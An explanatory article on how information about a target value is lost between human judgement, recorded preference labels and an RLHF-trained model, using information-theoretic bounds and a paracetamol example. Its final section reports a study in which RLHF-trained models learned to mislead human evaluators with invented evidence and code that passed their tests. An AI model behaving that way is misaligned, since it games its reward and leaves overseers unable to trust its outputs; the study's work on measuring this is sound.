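# How information about a target value is lost between human judgement, recorded labels and a trained model

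## What are the target value, the judgement and the recorded label?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's opinions of its answers. A language model first learns to predict text, and a good predictor will reproduce false or harmful text too. Developers therefore pay people to compare answers, train a second model on those comparisons to score answers, and adjust the first model until its answers score well. The method suits qualities that people recognise easily but can't write down as a formula.

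Training a model on human labels puts a person, a form and a database between what the developers care about and what the computer optimises, and information about the original goal can be lost at each of them. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication over noisy lines, provides a unit for measuring these losses. It also proves that later steps in the same chain cannot recover information lost at an earlier one.

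### How a preference label is made

An early large example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on its GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking yielded pairs of answers, with one preferred to the other. A reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, then learned to predict the contractors' choices. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model (the "policy") to produce answers to which the reward model gave higher numbers.

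The reward model turns its numbers into predictions with a formula from the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. The formula has no term for whether A was the better answer.

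Suppose a user with a bad cold asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. Answer A gives the usual limit of four grams in 24 hours and warns that many cold remedies contain paracetamol, which counts towards the limit. Answer B gives the same limit in a warmer tone and a tidier layout, but adds that the user can leave cold-and-flu sachets out of the count. Answer B is otherwise correct, but that last claim is false, and acting on it could lead to an overdose.

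The rules of a more recent dataset show how this pair might be labelled. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected 40,476 comparisons of answers from 17 models. Three to five annotators judge each pair independently. Each picks one of six grades, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), or marks that neither answer is valid, and writes a justification of 10 to 50 words. They may check claims with a search engine but may not use a language model.

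Say that four annotators skim answer B, like it, and give grades of 1, 1, 1 and 2, while a fifth looks up the sachets and gives −3. NVIDIA's procedure keeps the three grades that agree most, here the three 1s, then averages and rounds them. The stored entry is 1, "B slightly better", and the grade of the one person who checked drops out as an outlier. (If the three closest grades had still differed by more than 2, or if anyone had marked neither answer valid, the whole pair would have gone. An average that rounds to 0 stays in the published data as a tie, but the reward model doesn't train on it.)

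Other interfaces would have recorded different information. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF shows a thumbs-up button that records a single bit, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie, which makes even someone who sees no difference state a preference. Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

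### The four variables

The target value V is what the label is supposed to record, which here is the answer that is better by the intended criterion. If the criterion is factual accuracy, V is A. The judgement J is the opinion an annotator forms while reading, before clicking. For four of the five annotators above, J was B. The recorded label L is the entry in the training data. The learned model θ is whatever the developers fit to the labels, whether a reward model or a policy. The same scheme applies to methods that skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the labels.

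Two preprints base their theorems on nearly the same scheme, in different notation. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) splits the human part into an internal judgement and the feedback it produces. *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) treats the whole human part as one step from the target to a signal.

| Symbol | Meaning | Cao | Rodriguez Dominguez |
|---|---|---|---|
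| V | target value | U | Y* |
| J | judgement | H | no separate symbol |
| L | recorded label | Y | S |
| θ | learned model | π (decoder), θ (parameters) | Θ |

Cao uses Y for the label, while Rodriguez Dominguez uses Y* for the target. Cao also uses S for the public context, such as the prompt, while Rodriguez Dominguez's S covers both the judgement and the label. Merging these two matters more than the difference in notation, because a theorem about the single step from Y* to S can't distinguish an annotator who missed the sachets from a procedure that discarded the grade of the annotator who caught them.

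### Measuring what gets through

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. The formula is H(V) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), where p(v) is the probability of each possible value. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. V has an entropy of 1 bit for someone who has read both paracetamol answers and has no idea which is accurate, and 0 bits for a pharmacist.

Entropy depends on the number of possibilities, not the number of rows in a database. A contractor who ranked nine answers for InstructGPT produced 36 pairwise comparisons, but nine answers have only 362,880 strict orderings, so the 36 rows together hold at most about 18.5 bits. Ouyang and colleagues encountered this redundancy in practice. When they shuffled such comparisons together as if they were separate data points, the reward model overfitted after a single pass.

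Mutual information is the part of the uncertainty about one variable that knowing another removes. For V and J, it is I(V;J) = H(V) − H(V|J), where H(V|J) is the average uncertainty about V that remains once J is known. If A and B are equally likely to be the accurate answer in pairs like the paracetamol one, H(V) is 1 bit. If an annotator picks the accurate answer 80% of the time, whichever it is, knowing the pick leaves an 80–20 uncertainty, or 0.72 bits. I(V;J) is therefore 0.28 bits, a little over a quarter of the original uncertainty.

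An annotator who guesses at random conveys no information about V, but one who is always wrong conveys the full bit, because anyone who knew of the habit could reverse the picks. A reward model fitted to the always-wrong annotator's labels could contain all the information about V and still score the false answer higher every time. Measuring information can therefore show that some errors are unavoidable, but not that a model correctly uses the information it has.

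The four variables form a Markov chain, V → J → L → θ, if each one depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. If an observer already knows what the annotator thinks, knowing the pharmacology doesn't help to predict the click. The training program receives only the labels, so the trained model depends on the annotators' judgements only through them.

The developers fit θ to thousands of labels, and a label on another paracetamol question may carry information about this one, so V, J and L have to stand for whole lists of targets, judgements and labels. The training program also receives the prompts and answers, so every quantity has to be conditional on that text. Cao conditions on the context S throughout. Rodriguez Dominguez is looser. The target there is a fixed function of the input X, and the learner gets X along with the signal, but the chain Y* → S → Θ leaves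 X out. Conditioning on X and treating the function as unknown at the outset repairs the chain. Rodriguez Dominguez states the assumption that matters most, that all information about the target during training comes through the human signal. A model pretrained on text about paracetamol violates this assumption, and the labels then no longer limit how much information the model can have about the target.

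For a chain that does hold, the data processing inequality follows:

I(V;θ) ≤ I(V;L) ≤ I(V;J) ≤ H(V).

No stage can hold more information about the target than the stage before it. The proof is short. Consider how much J and L together reveal about V, and count it in two orders, first J and then L, or first L and then J:

I(V;J) + I(V;L|J) = I(V;L) + I(V;J|L).

In a Markov chain, the label adds no information about V once the judgement is known, so I(V;L|J) = 0 and I(V;L) = I(V;J) − I(V;J|L). Mutual information is never negative, so the label can't carry more information about V than the judgement does. By the same argument, θ can't carry more than the label does. The subtracted term, I(V;J|L), is the information about V that the annotators could still give someone who had read the label. If they would have nothing to add, the label carries as much information about V as the judgement does.

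Averaging does not break the rule, even though three annotators together often do better than one. The average draws on three judgements, so J has to be the list of all of them, and the average contains no more information about V than the list does. In the paracetamol case, the list included a −3 and a written reason that could have mentioned the sachets, but the stored 1 includes neither.

Cao applies the inequality to the human part of the chain, and Rodriguez Dominguez applies it to the step from human signal to model. The inequality is a textbook result, so applying it proves nothing new about information. The preprints add the choice to model a person as a noisy channel and the theorems derived from that choice.

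The losses can now go into one account:

H(V) − I(V;θ) = [H(V) − I(V;J)] + [I(V;J) − I(V;L)] + [I(V;L) − I(V;θ)].

The left side is all the information about the target that the model lacks. The right side is the sum of the drops in information from value to judgement, from judgement to label, and from label to model. The middle terms cancel, so the equation holds for any four variables. The chain is needed only to ensure that no bracket is negative. With the 80% annotator, the first bracket is 0.72 bits per pair, which leaves 0.28 bits that the later stages can keep or lose.

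This account only records where information is lost. A small bracket doesn't show that a stage works well, because the size of a later bracket depends on how much information reached that stage. A crude form loses very little when the annotators noticed nothing, and its bracket might grow if they were replaced with pharmacists, who would notice more.

### What the target is

The first bracket can't be computed until someone has defined V, and developers often don't state their definition. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators may play: they extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence of some fact, or have authority to decide. Coyne is concerned with how developers should choose, instruct and check annotators, but each role also implies a different definition of V. The same clicks on the same pair can involve a large first loss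 under one definition and none under another.

If annotators extend the designers' judgement, V is what the designers would have said if they had had time to look at the pair themselves. Coyne reads InstructGPT this way, citing its researchers' remark that "we are aligning to our preferences". The first loss is then whatever annotators get wrong about the designers' judgement. In the paracetamol pair, if the designers would also have missed the sachets, V is B, and the annotators who chose B reported it correctly. Coyne allows that designers may simply want the model to get the facts right, in which case the facts are the target again.

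When annotators give evidence of a fact, V is that fact, regardless of anyone's opinion. Coyne's example of such a question is whether a model gets a medication dose right, so this is the natural reading of the paracetamol pair. Under this reading, an annotator who overlooks the false claim adds to the first loss. Agreement among annotators doesn't rule out this loss, since four people can overlook the same sentence.

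Evidence can also concern what a community believes, for instance whether most people would find a song lyric offensive. V might then be a proportion, say 35% of the population, and one person's sincere opinion is a sample of size one, which tells us little about V even if that person knows their own mind perfectly. Disagreement between annotators is then part of what the developers want to find out, whereas it would count as noise if the question were about a dose. InstructGPT's annotators faced a related problem with individual prompts. They had to guess what the user who wrote each prompt wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that these guesses could be wrong.

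When annotators act as an authority, their decision counts because of who they are, much as a legislature's vote settles a matter without being evidence that the majority is correct. The target value V is then the judgement J itself, so H(V|J) is zero and the first stage loses no information by definition. Recording the judgement on a form and training the model can still lose a lot of information.

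Under Coyne's conditions, a developer cannot claim that zero for every dataset. A single annotator has no authority merely from doing the job. The group has to be a random or representative selection of the public, and the designers have to consent, at least implicitly, to being bound by its judgement. Coyne reserves the role for questions on which reasonable people go on disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter, such as how a model should handle political controversy. Whether sachets contain paracetamol is not such a question, because it can be settled without a panel's judgement. The definition also depends on the panel having a settled judgement to report, but Lambert holds that preferences drift during and after labelling.

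These roles tend to be less distinct in real datasets. Coyne points to an InstructGPT instruction that asked annotators to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying whether to follow company policy, their own understanding of these words or the community's. If annotators interpret the instruction differently, the labels in one file reflect several targets, so there is no single V from which to measure the loss.

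The target can also change between training and testing. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness when criteria conflicted in the training data, but told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because this was what they really cared about. An annotator who spotted the error about the sachets but still found B more helpful overall could have followed the instructions both times by choosing B in training and A in the evaluation.

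## How do the losses of successive stages combine?

Suppose a developer collects many pairs of answers like the paracetamol pair, and either answer is equally likely to be the accurate one. V then has an entropy of 1 bit per pair. Suppose also that an annotator picks the wrong answer 15% of the time, whichever answer is accurate, and that the recording step reverses either pick 5% of the time, through misclicks or a script that swaps two columns. Information theorists call each of these stages a binary symmetric channel because it has two possible inputs, two possible outputs and the same chance of flipping either input.

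A stored label is wrong when exactly one of the two steps flips it, because a second flip undoes the first. The chance of that is

0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.185.

Here h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The judgement carries 1 − h(0.15) = 0.39 bits about V, and the stored label carries 1 − h(0.185) = 0.31 bits. Judging therefore loses 0.61 bits per pair, and recording loses another 0.08. On these figures, the annotators seem to cause almost nine-tenths of this loss.

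### Drops in bits depend on the order

If the annotators instead have the 5% error rate and the recording step has the 15% rate, the combined error rate is still 18.5%. The labels are exactly as informative as before, but the drop in information at each stage changes.

| | Judging errs 15%, recording 5% | Judging errs 5%, recording 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Bits about V in the judgement | 0.39 | 0.71 |
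| Bits about V in the label | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Drop at judging | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Drop at recording | 0.08 | 0.40 |

A stage with a 15% error rate loses 0.61 bits if it comes first and 0.40 bits if it comes second. The second stage has less information to lose, and some of the picks it flips were already wrong, so flipping corrects them.

A developer who can fix only one stage needs to know how many more bits the labels would carry if that stage made no errors. Without the 15% judging errors, the labels would carry 0.71 bits, a gain of 0.40. Without the 5% recording errors, they would carry 0.39 bits, a gain of 0.08. These gains are the same whichever stage comes first. With the original rates, the drop of 0.61 bits at judging overstates the gain from perfect annotators by about half, because the recording step would still flip 5% of their picks.

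The stage with the largest drop may not be the best one to repair. Suppose judging errs 10% of the time and recording errs 12% of the time. Judging then loses 0.47 bits and recording loses 0.24. Making judging perfect would add only 0.18 bits to the labels, while making recording perfect would add 0.24.

The gains from repairing each stage alone also don't add up to the total loss. In the 15% and 5% example, they sum to just under half a bit, but the labels lack 0.69 bits. The developer recovers the other 0.2 bits only by repairing both stages. Most real repairs are partial. Reducing the annotators' error rate from 15% to 10% adds 0.11 bits, while eliminating the recording errors adds 0.08, so the choice between them may depend on cost.

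### The contraction coefficient

The data processing inequality says only that a later stage can't add information about the target. A strong data processing inequality also says how much a noisy stage must remove. For a chain U → X → Y, it takes the form

I(U;Y) ≤ η × I(U;X),

where η, the contraction coefficient, is the largest fraction of incoming information that the stage from X to Y can pass, whatever U is. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey such results and give the value for a binary symmetric stage with error rate p:

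η = (1 − 2p)².

A stage that always or never errs has a coefficient of 1, and one that errs half the time has a coefficient of 0.

The coefficient is 0.49 for the 15% stage and 0.81 for the 5% stage. The coefficient of the two stages together is (1 − 2 × 0.185)² = 0.397, which is the product of the two. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, of which the 15% stage contributes 77% and the 5% stage 23%, whichever comes first.

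The coefficient η is an upper limit on the fraction of information a stage passes on, and the actual fraction depends on how much information the stage receives. The 15% stage passes 39% when it receives the full bit, and 43% when it comes second and receives 0.71 bits. Polyanskiy and Wu state that, in general, the best achievable fraction falls as the incoming information grows and approaches η as that information shrinks to zero.

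Signals in preference data are often faint. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two models is more accurate, and the more accurate model wins 55% of comparisons. If both models are initially equally likely to be the more accurate one, observing V for one pair gives only 0.0072 bits of information about which it is. Observing the stored label instead gives 0.0029 bits, almost exactly 39.7% as much. For this question, 10,000 stored labels are about as informative as 3,970 direct observations of V.

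The additive accounting is the right one for describing a particular dataset, because its drops sum to the information that the labels lack. The coefficients are better for comparing forms or annotator pools, because they describe a stage independently of the rest of the chain. They also rank full repairs correctly when the target is a fair coin and all the stages are binary and symmetric, because removing the smallest factor leaves the largest product. In the example with 10% and 12% errors, the coefficients are 0.64 and 0.58, and recording, which has the smaller one, is the better stage to repair. For other chains, the safe procedure is to recalculate the information in the labels with the proposed repair in place.

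In the original example, the coefficient also converts exactly into bits. Guo (2026), in *A Sharp Mutual Information Bound for Binary Pairs*, proves that two binary variables with contraction coefficient s share at most

1 − h((1 − √s)/2) bits.

The square root of 0.397 is 0.63, so the bound is 1 − h(0.185), or the same 0.31 bits. Equality holds only for a fair coin passed through a symmetric stage, or for variables that share no information. A lopsided binary pair with the same coefficient carries fewer than 0.31 bits. Guo's paper is a single-author preprint, and Guo reports that an AI system generated the first proof, which Guo then simplified and reworked. The example doesn't depend on that proof, because the 0.31 bits can be calculated directly.

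Guo's s depends on both a stage and the distribution of its inputs, while η depends only on the stage, a distinction explained in *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015). The two are equal for a symmetric stage with two equally likely inputs, but they can differ if, say, the first answer in a pair is usually the accurate one. A value of s taken from one dataset may therefore be wrong for another, even if the annotators make errors at the same rates.

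### Branches and long chains

Polyanskiy and Wu also interpret the product intuitively. A stage with coefficient η is never more informative than a channel that delivers its input intact with probability η and otherwise delivers a blank. In the example, judging can be pictured as delivering the target intact with probability 0.49 and recording as doing so with probability 0.81, so the target gets through both with probability 0.49 × 0.81 ≈ 0.397.

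This picture also covers a judgement that is recorded in more than one way. NVIDIA's annotators, for example, gave both a grade and a written reason. Suppose the grade has a coefficient of 0.81, the reason has one of 0.5, and their errors are independent given the judgement. At least one of the two records survives with probability 1 − 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.905. Together, they therefore have a coefficient of at most 0.49 × 0.905 ≈ 0.443, up from 0.397 for the grade alone. More records of the same judgement could not raise this limit above 0.49.

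Long chains lose information quickly even if each step is fairly accurate. *Information Theory of Molecular Communication* (2016), which deals with signals that molecules carry, gives the error rate after m binary symmetric stages with error rate p:

q = (1 − (1 − 2p)^m)/2.

If a stage records the result of a fair coin flip with a 5% error rate, it preserves 0.71 of the original 1 bit of information. Five such stages in a row preserve 0.27 bits, and ten preserve 0.09. Information also declines exponentially when any other stage with finitely many values is repeated, provided every input can produce every output. This doesn't apply to a fixed rule such as rounding a grade, because rounding a second time loses nothing more.

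Training can also contain such a chain. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (Wang, Gao and Calmon, 2021) studies algorithms that add random noise to a model's parameters at every update. Each update weakens the dependence of the parameters on examples used earlier, so the paper's generalization bound gives early examples less weight as training continues. The result concerns noise that the algorithm adds, as in some methods for protecting privacy, and doesn't show that ordinary training loses information about early labels at this rate.

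### Errors in one direction

The arithmetic so far relies on errors being equally likely in both directions. Annotators checking for dangerous claims may instead miss many real ones and seldom invent any. Let V now record whether an answer contains such a claim, with even odds, and let annotators miss 30% of the dangerous answers but never flag a safe one. Compare two faulty recording steps:

- The first deletes 30% of the flags and never adds any. The labels then miss 51% of the dangerous answers and contain no false flags.
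- The second keeps every flag but adds one to 30% of the unflagged answers. The labels then miss 21% of the dangerous answers and falsely flag 30% of the safe ones.

In both cases 25.5% of the labels are wrong, but the step that deletes flags leaves 0.30 bits about V, while the step that adds them leaves 0.18. A flag still proves that a claim is dangerous after deletions, whereas additions also put flags on claims that aren't dangerous.

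The product of coefficients doesn't reveal this difference. If a stage turns 0 into 1 with probability c and 1 into 0 with probability d, its coefficient, in the form Guo gives, is

η = (√((1 − c)(1 − d)) − √(cd))².

Each of the stages above has a coefficient of 0.7, so the product is 0.49 in both cases. The true coefficient of the chain is also 0.49 when both stages lose flags, but it is 0.24, about half the product, when one stage loses flags and the other adds them. In general, then, the product is only an upper limit, and a developer has to know which errors each stage makes as well as its overall error rate.

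### Why the smaller capacity is rarely reached

The capacity of a stage is the most information it can pass per use, whatever the distribution of its inputs. A binary symmetric stage passes the most when its two input values are equally likely, so the capacities in the original example are 0.39 bits for judging and 0.71 bits for recording. A chain cannot pass more than the smallest capacity among its stages, so the limit here is 0.39 bits, and the labels carry 0.31 bits.

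Cao's theorems use this smaller capacity, which Cao calls a conservative bound. Cao says not to expect equality, because the conditions that are best for one stage may be incompatible with those that are best for the other. That can't explain the gap in this example, where both error rates are fixed and a 50/50 split between the two values is best for both stages. Here the gap arises because recording adds errors to those already made in judging. The bound would be exact if either stage made no errors.

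On a telephone line, engineers can approach the smallest capacity of any section by adding redundancy to a message before sending it, then correcting errors and re-encoding it between noisy sections. Nobody encodes the accuracy of an answer like this before an annotator reads it. The smallest capacity also does not depend on the number of stages. For ten successive stages with a 5% error rate each, it is 0.71 bits, about eight times the information that gets through all ten.

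### Learning from corrupted labels

The quantities so far describe information, but a developer usually wants to know how many mistakes the trained model will make. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) connects the two. It describes a corruption as a table that gives the probability of each recorded label for each true label. It calls this table a Markov transition, while the earlier preprint *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) uses the more common name, Markov kernel. Multiplying the tables for two successive corruptions gives the table for their combined effect. For the 15% and 5% tables, the combined probability of a wrong label is 18.5%, whichever label is true.

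If the combined table is known, training can correct for the errors on average. Training normally penalises a model for disagreeing with a recorded label. At an 18.5% error rate, the corrected penalty is 1.29 times the penalty measured against the recorded label, minus 0.29 times the penalty measured against the opposite label. Averaged over the errors, this equals the penalty that clean labels would have given. The correction doesn't fix individual labels, and the corrected penalties vary more, so learning needs more data. The correction uses only the combined error rate, so it doesn't require knowing which stage caused the errors, although that matters for repairing the process.

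Van Rooyen and Williamson use a coefficient called clarity to measure how much a corruption must hurt any learner. Clarity is the largest fraction of the difference between two probability distributions that survives the corruption. Suppose one hypothesis says that answer A is better in 60% of pairs and another says 50%. After the 18.5% errors, the expected shares are 56.3% and 50%, so the difference shrinks from 10 points to 6.3. The clarity is 0.63, the product of 0.7 and 0.9 for the separate stages. The coefficient for mutual information is 0.63², or 0.397, because information about a small difference shrinks with the square of that difference.

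Van Rooyen and Williamson's lower bound on risk, the expected excess error of the best learner in the worst case, is the same for n corrupted labels as for clarity × n clean ones. In the example, where clarity is 0.63, 10,000 corrupted labels are therefore worth at most 6,300 clean ones. They add that if the clean bound has the common form C/√n, the corrupted bound is C/√(0.63n), which is 26% higher.

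That last step needs a different proof. Their method bounds the difference between two whole datasets by n times the difference for a single label. With a bounded penalty, two hypotheses that are hard to tell apart from one example also can't require very different predictions, so the resulting lower bound shrinks at least as fast as 1/n and can't take the form C/√n. A proof based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference that underlies mutual information, can give a bound of that form. If the rival hypotheses differ only in the labels and not in which prompts occur, the coefficient in that proof is 0.397. For such a bound, the 10,000 labels are then worth at most 3,970 clean ones, the same ratio as in the comparison of two models.

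The choice of coefficient can change which labels a developer should buy. Van Rooyen and Williamson suggest choosing the data with the most clarity per unit of cost. Suppose labels from perfect annotators cost 50% more and the recording errors stay the same. Clarity per unit of cost would fall slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, which favours the cheaper labels. The coefficient for mutual information, per unit of cost, would rise from 0.40 to 0.54, which favours the better annotators.

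Both calculations assume that the chance of an error is the same for every pair, and van Rooyen and Williamson leave aside errors that depend on the example. Real annotators are more likely to overlook a false claim about cold remedies than a misspelt capital city. An average error rate of 15% could come from annotators who are always right on 70% of pairs and guess on the rest. If a learner can tell the two kinds of pair apart from the text, these judgements give it 0.7 bits per pair on average instead of 0.39, but all of that information is about the pairs that the annotators always judge correctly.

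## What is lost between the target value and the judgement?

Annotators miss some differences because finding them takes work. The false claim about cold-and-flu sachets reads like the true sentences around it until somebody checks it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, expresses this as a formula for the annotator's choice and works out how much such a choice can reveal. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its proofs are short and use standard tools, so the main doubt is whether the formula describes real annotators.

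### Attention as a multiplier

Let Δ be how much better answer A is than answer B. The target value V is A if Δ is positive and B if it is negative. Xing uses Δ to mean the difference that an annotator would find after taking in all the relevant evidence and applying the intended criterion.

The formula uses log-odds, which for a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 73% has log-odds of 1. In Xing's model, the log-odds that an annotator chooses A are

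η + βΔ.

The attention multiplier β is zero or more, and sets how strongly a real difference in value affects the choice. If β = 0, the difference has no effect. The default η covers everything that favours one answer regardless of Δ, such as its position on the screen or its format. With β = 1 and η = 0, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the true values as scores.

Suppose that 80% of annotators would choose the warmer, tidier answer B in the paracetamol pair, as four of the five did. The log-odds for A are then −1.39. Suppose also that accuracy makes A much better (Δ = 2), but hardly anyone checks the claim (β = 0.05). Then βΔ is only 0.1, so the default must be −1.49. If the annotators had checked properly (β = 1) and had the same preference for B's style, 62% would have chosen A.

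Xing's formula gives the probability of the recorded label, so it combines judging and recording in one step. Using it for the judgement alone assumes that annotators record the label they judged to be right.

The idea behind the formula is rational inattention, a theory from economics in which people pay attention only where they expect it to be worth the cost. The evaluator picks a strategy for examining the evidence and choosing, and tries to maximise

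expected payoff − κ × (mutual information between evidence and choice),

where κ is the cost of a unit of information. If the best strategy sometimes picks A and sometimes B, its log-odds for given evidence are α + (payoff difference)/κ. So β is 1/κ, and attention is low where information is expensive. The term α is the log-odds of the evaluator's overall rate of choosing A, which depends on what the evaluator expected before looking.

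Xing calls η + βΔ a "reduced form", meaning an equation that describes behaviour without following from a full model of it, and doesn't claim to have derived it from this theory. The theory gives the log-odds only for particular evidence, and doesn't determine how often each label occurs overall. It also doesn't account for pure order and format effects, which Xing adds to η. The formula is exact in one case, when the evidence is already settled, the evaluator doesn't know it in advance, and the best strategy uses both choices.

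That last condition can easily fail. Suppose an evaluator knows that a model is right 75% of the time and must accept or reject its answer, with equal stakes either way. Solving Xing's optimisation problem for this case shows that examining the answer is worthwhile only if the payoff difference divided by κ exceeds ln 3, or about 1.1. Below that, the best strategy is to accept every answer unread, so the judgements carry no information about which answers are wrong. The threshold rises to 2.9 for a model that is right 95% of the time, so on this theory evaluators have less reason to examine answers as models improve.

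### Close answers and hidden differences

A comparison may be hard because the answers are close in value, or because the difference is large but hard to see. Suppose two answers about paracetamol are both accurate and one is slightly clearer, so that Δ = 0.1, and annotators see the difference easily, so that β = 1. Suppose also that the original pair, with Δ = 2 and β = 0.05, is rewritten so that style no longer favours either answer. In both cases the log-odds are 0.1, and 52.5% of annotators choose the better answer. A reward model fitted to enough of these votes would learn a score gap of 0.1 for each pair, which is correct for the first but 20 times too small for the second. More votes would give a more precise estimate of the 52.5% but wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

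Xing therefore warns against reading an even split as indifference, especially when safety is at stake. A label that is hard to predict can also carry little information about which answer is better, although people who design surveys and experiments often treat an even split as the most informative place to collect another label because the outcome is hardest to predict there. Suppose Δ is +1 or −1 with equal odds and there is no default. Half the labels will be A whatever β is, so each label has an entropy of 1 bit. The label carries 0.16 bits about which answer is better at β = 1, 0.0018 bits at β = 0.1, and none at β = 0.

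For small β, Xing shows that the information is approximately

½ × p(1 − p) × β² × (variance of Δ),

where p is the probability of choosing A on the default alone. The result is in nats, units of about 1.44 bits. A strong default reduces the information too. One of −1.49, as in the paracetamol pair, leaves about 60% of what the same attention would give without it.

A related quantity, Fisher information, measures how precisely observations can estimate an unknown number. With n independent labels, the standard error of an unbiased estimate of Δ is at least 1/√(n × Fisher information per label). In Xing's model, the Fisher information per label is β²q(1 − q), where q is the actual probability of choosing A, so it can't exceed β²/4. To estimate Δ with a standard error of 0.1, a developer needs at least 400 labels at β = 1 and 40,000 at β = 0.1.

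### Value, attention and default look alike

Those counts apply only if the developer already knows β and η. Otherwise, the developer can learn only the sum η + βΔ from the votes, and many combinations of η, β and Δ give the same sum. Each row below lists one combination for which the predicted share of annotators choosing B is exactly 80%.

| Δ | β | η | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.39 | 1 | 0 | B is better, and annotators can tell |
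| 0 | 1 | −1.39 | The answers are equally good, and B has the more attractive style |
| 2 | 0.05 | −1.49 | A is much better, but few annotators notice |

Xing proves that for any set of values a developer proposes, and any multipliers, some set of defaults fits the votes perfectly. A larger reward model wouldn't help, because the competing explanations predict identical data.

The result is less severe if the developer can rule out defaults. With η = 0 and β above zero, the better answer gets more than half the votes in the long run. The votes then show which answer is better but still not by how much. For a single pair, then, low attention weakens the signal, and only a default can reverse it. (When β differs between pairs, a model that gives each answer one score can still rank answers wrongly, but that error arises in fitting the model.)

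Even without defaults, finding the better answer can take many votes. Suppose the developer knows β and knows that Δ is either +δ or −δ. To keep the chance of picking the wrong answer at or below ε in both cases, Xing shows that the number of independent labels must satisfy

n ≥ 2(1 − 2ε)² / (βδ × tanh(βδ/2)),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to its argument when the argument is small. For δ = 1 and ε = 5%, the numerator is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. At β = 1, the denominator is 0.462, so the developer needs at least 4 labels. At β = 0.1, it is 0.0050, and the minimum is 325. At β = 0, no number is enough.

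These are lower limits, and the number of labels actually needed is higher. A majority vote, the best possible rule here, needs 11 labels at β = 1 and about 1,080 at β = 0.1. The rate of increase is more reliable than the limits themselves. The number of labels needed grows roughly as the inverse square of attention, so a tenfold drop in attention requires about a hundred times as many labels.

### Evaluators who missed known errors

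Xing's results don't show how often real evaluators miss large differences. To measure that, researchers need to know the truth independently of the evaluators, so the experiments use factual questions and computer programs. These experiments don't measure how much information is lost when people judge matters of taste.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge a model's outputs less accurately after RLHF than before. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers each had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct decisions.

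For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, which imitates how their evaluators checked code.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before → after RLHF |
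|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

RLHF hardly changed how often the outputs were correct. The first column of figures covers only cases that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The question task had two options, so the model must have picked the same wrong answer both times and changed only its argument.

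After RLHF, evaluators approved 65% and 70% of the wrong answers to the questions. Inattention alone can't explain these figures, because evaluators with β at zero and no default would approve only half. In Xing's terms, a default must have pulled them towards the answer the model was defending. Wen and colleagues read the arguments and found that the model had invented evidence before RLHF too, but that afterwards its inventions were more convincing and its reasoning more consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

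Evaluators kept up their effort after the model was trained, using the full three minutes on questions as before and spending slightly longer on programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540). When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, it gave more correct outputs and misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The time limits restrict what the experiment proves, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in three minutes. The models were also small and are now old, and evaluators judged one output at a time instead of comparing two.

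In a more recent experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew some Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants handed over 43 of the 71 defective programs with the defect still in place. For 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

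These were hidden differences, because the code failed to do what the task required. In one task, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, since the balance should have been zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 cases. In 39, participants never recognised the defect. In 34 of those, they hadn't produced any evidence that could reveal it. Some had relied on the automatic checks, while others had rerun the example provided or asked the agent to check its own work. In the other five, they had the evidence but misread it.

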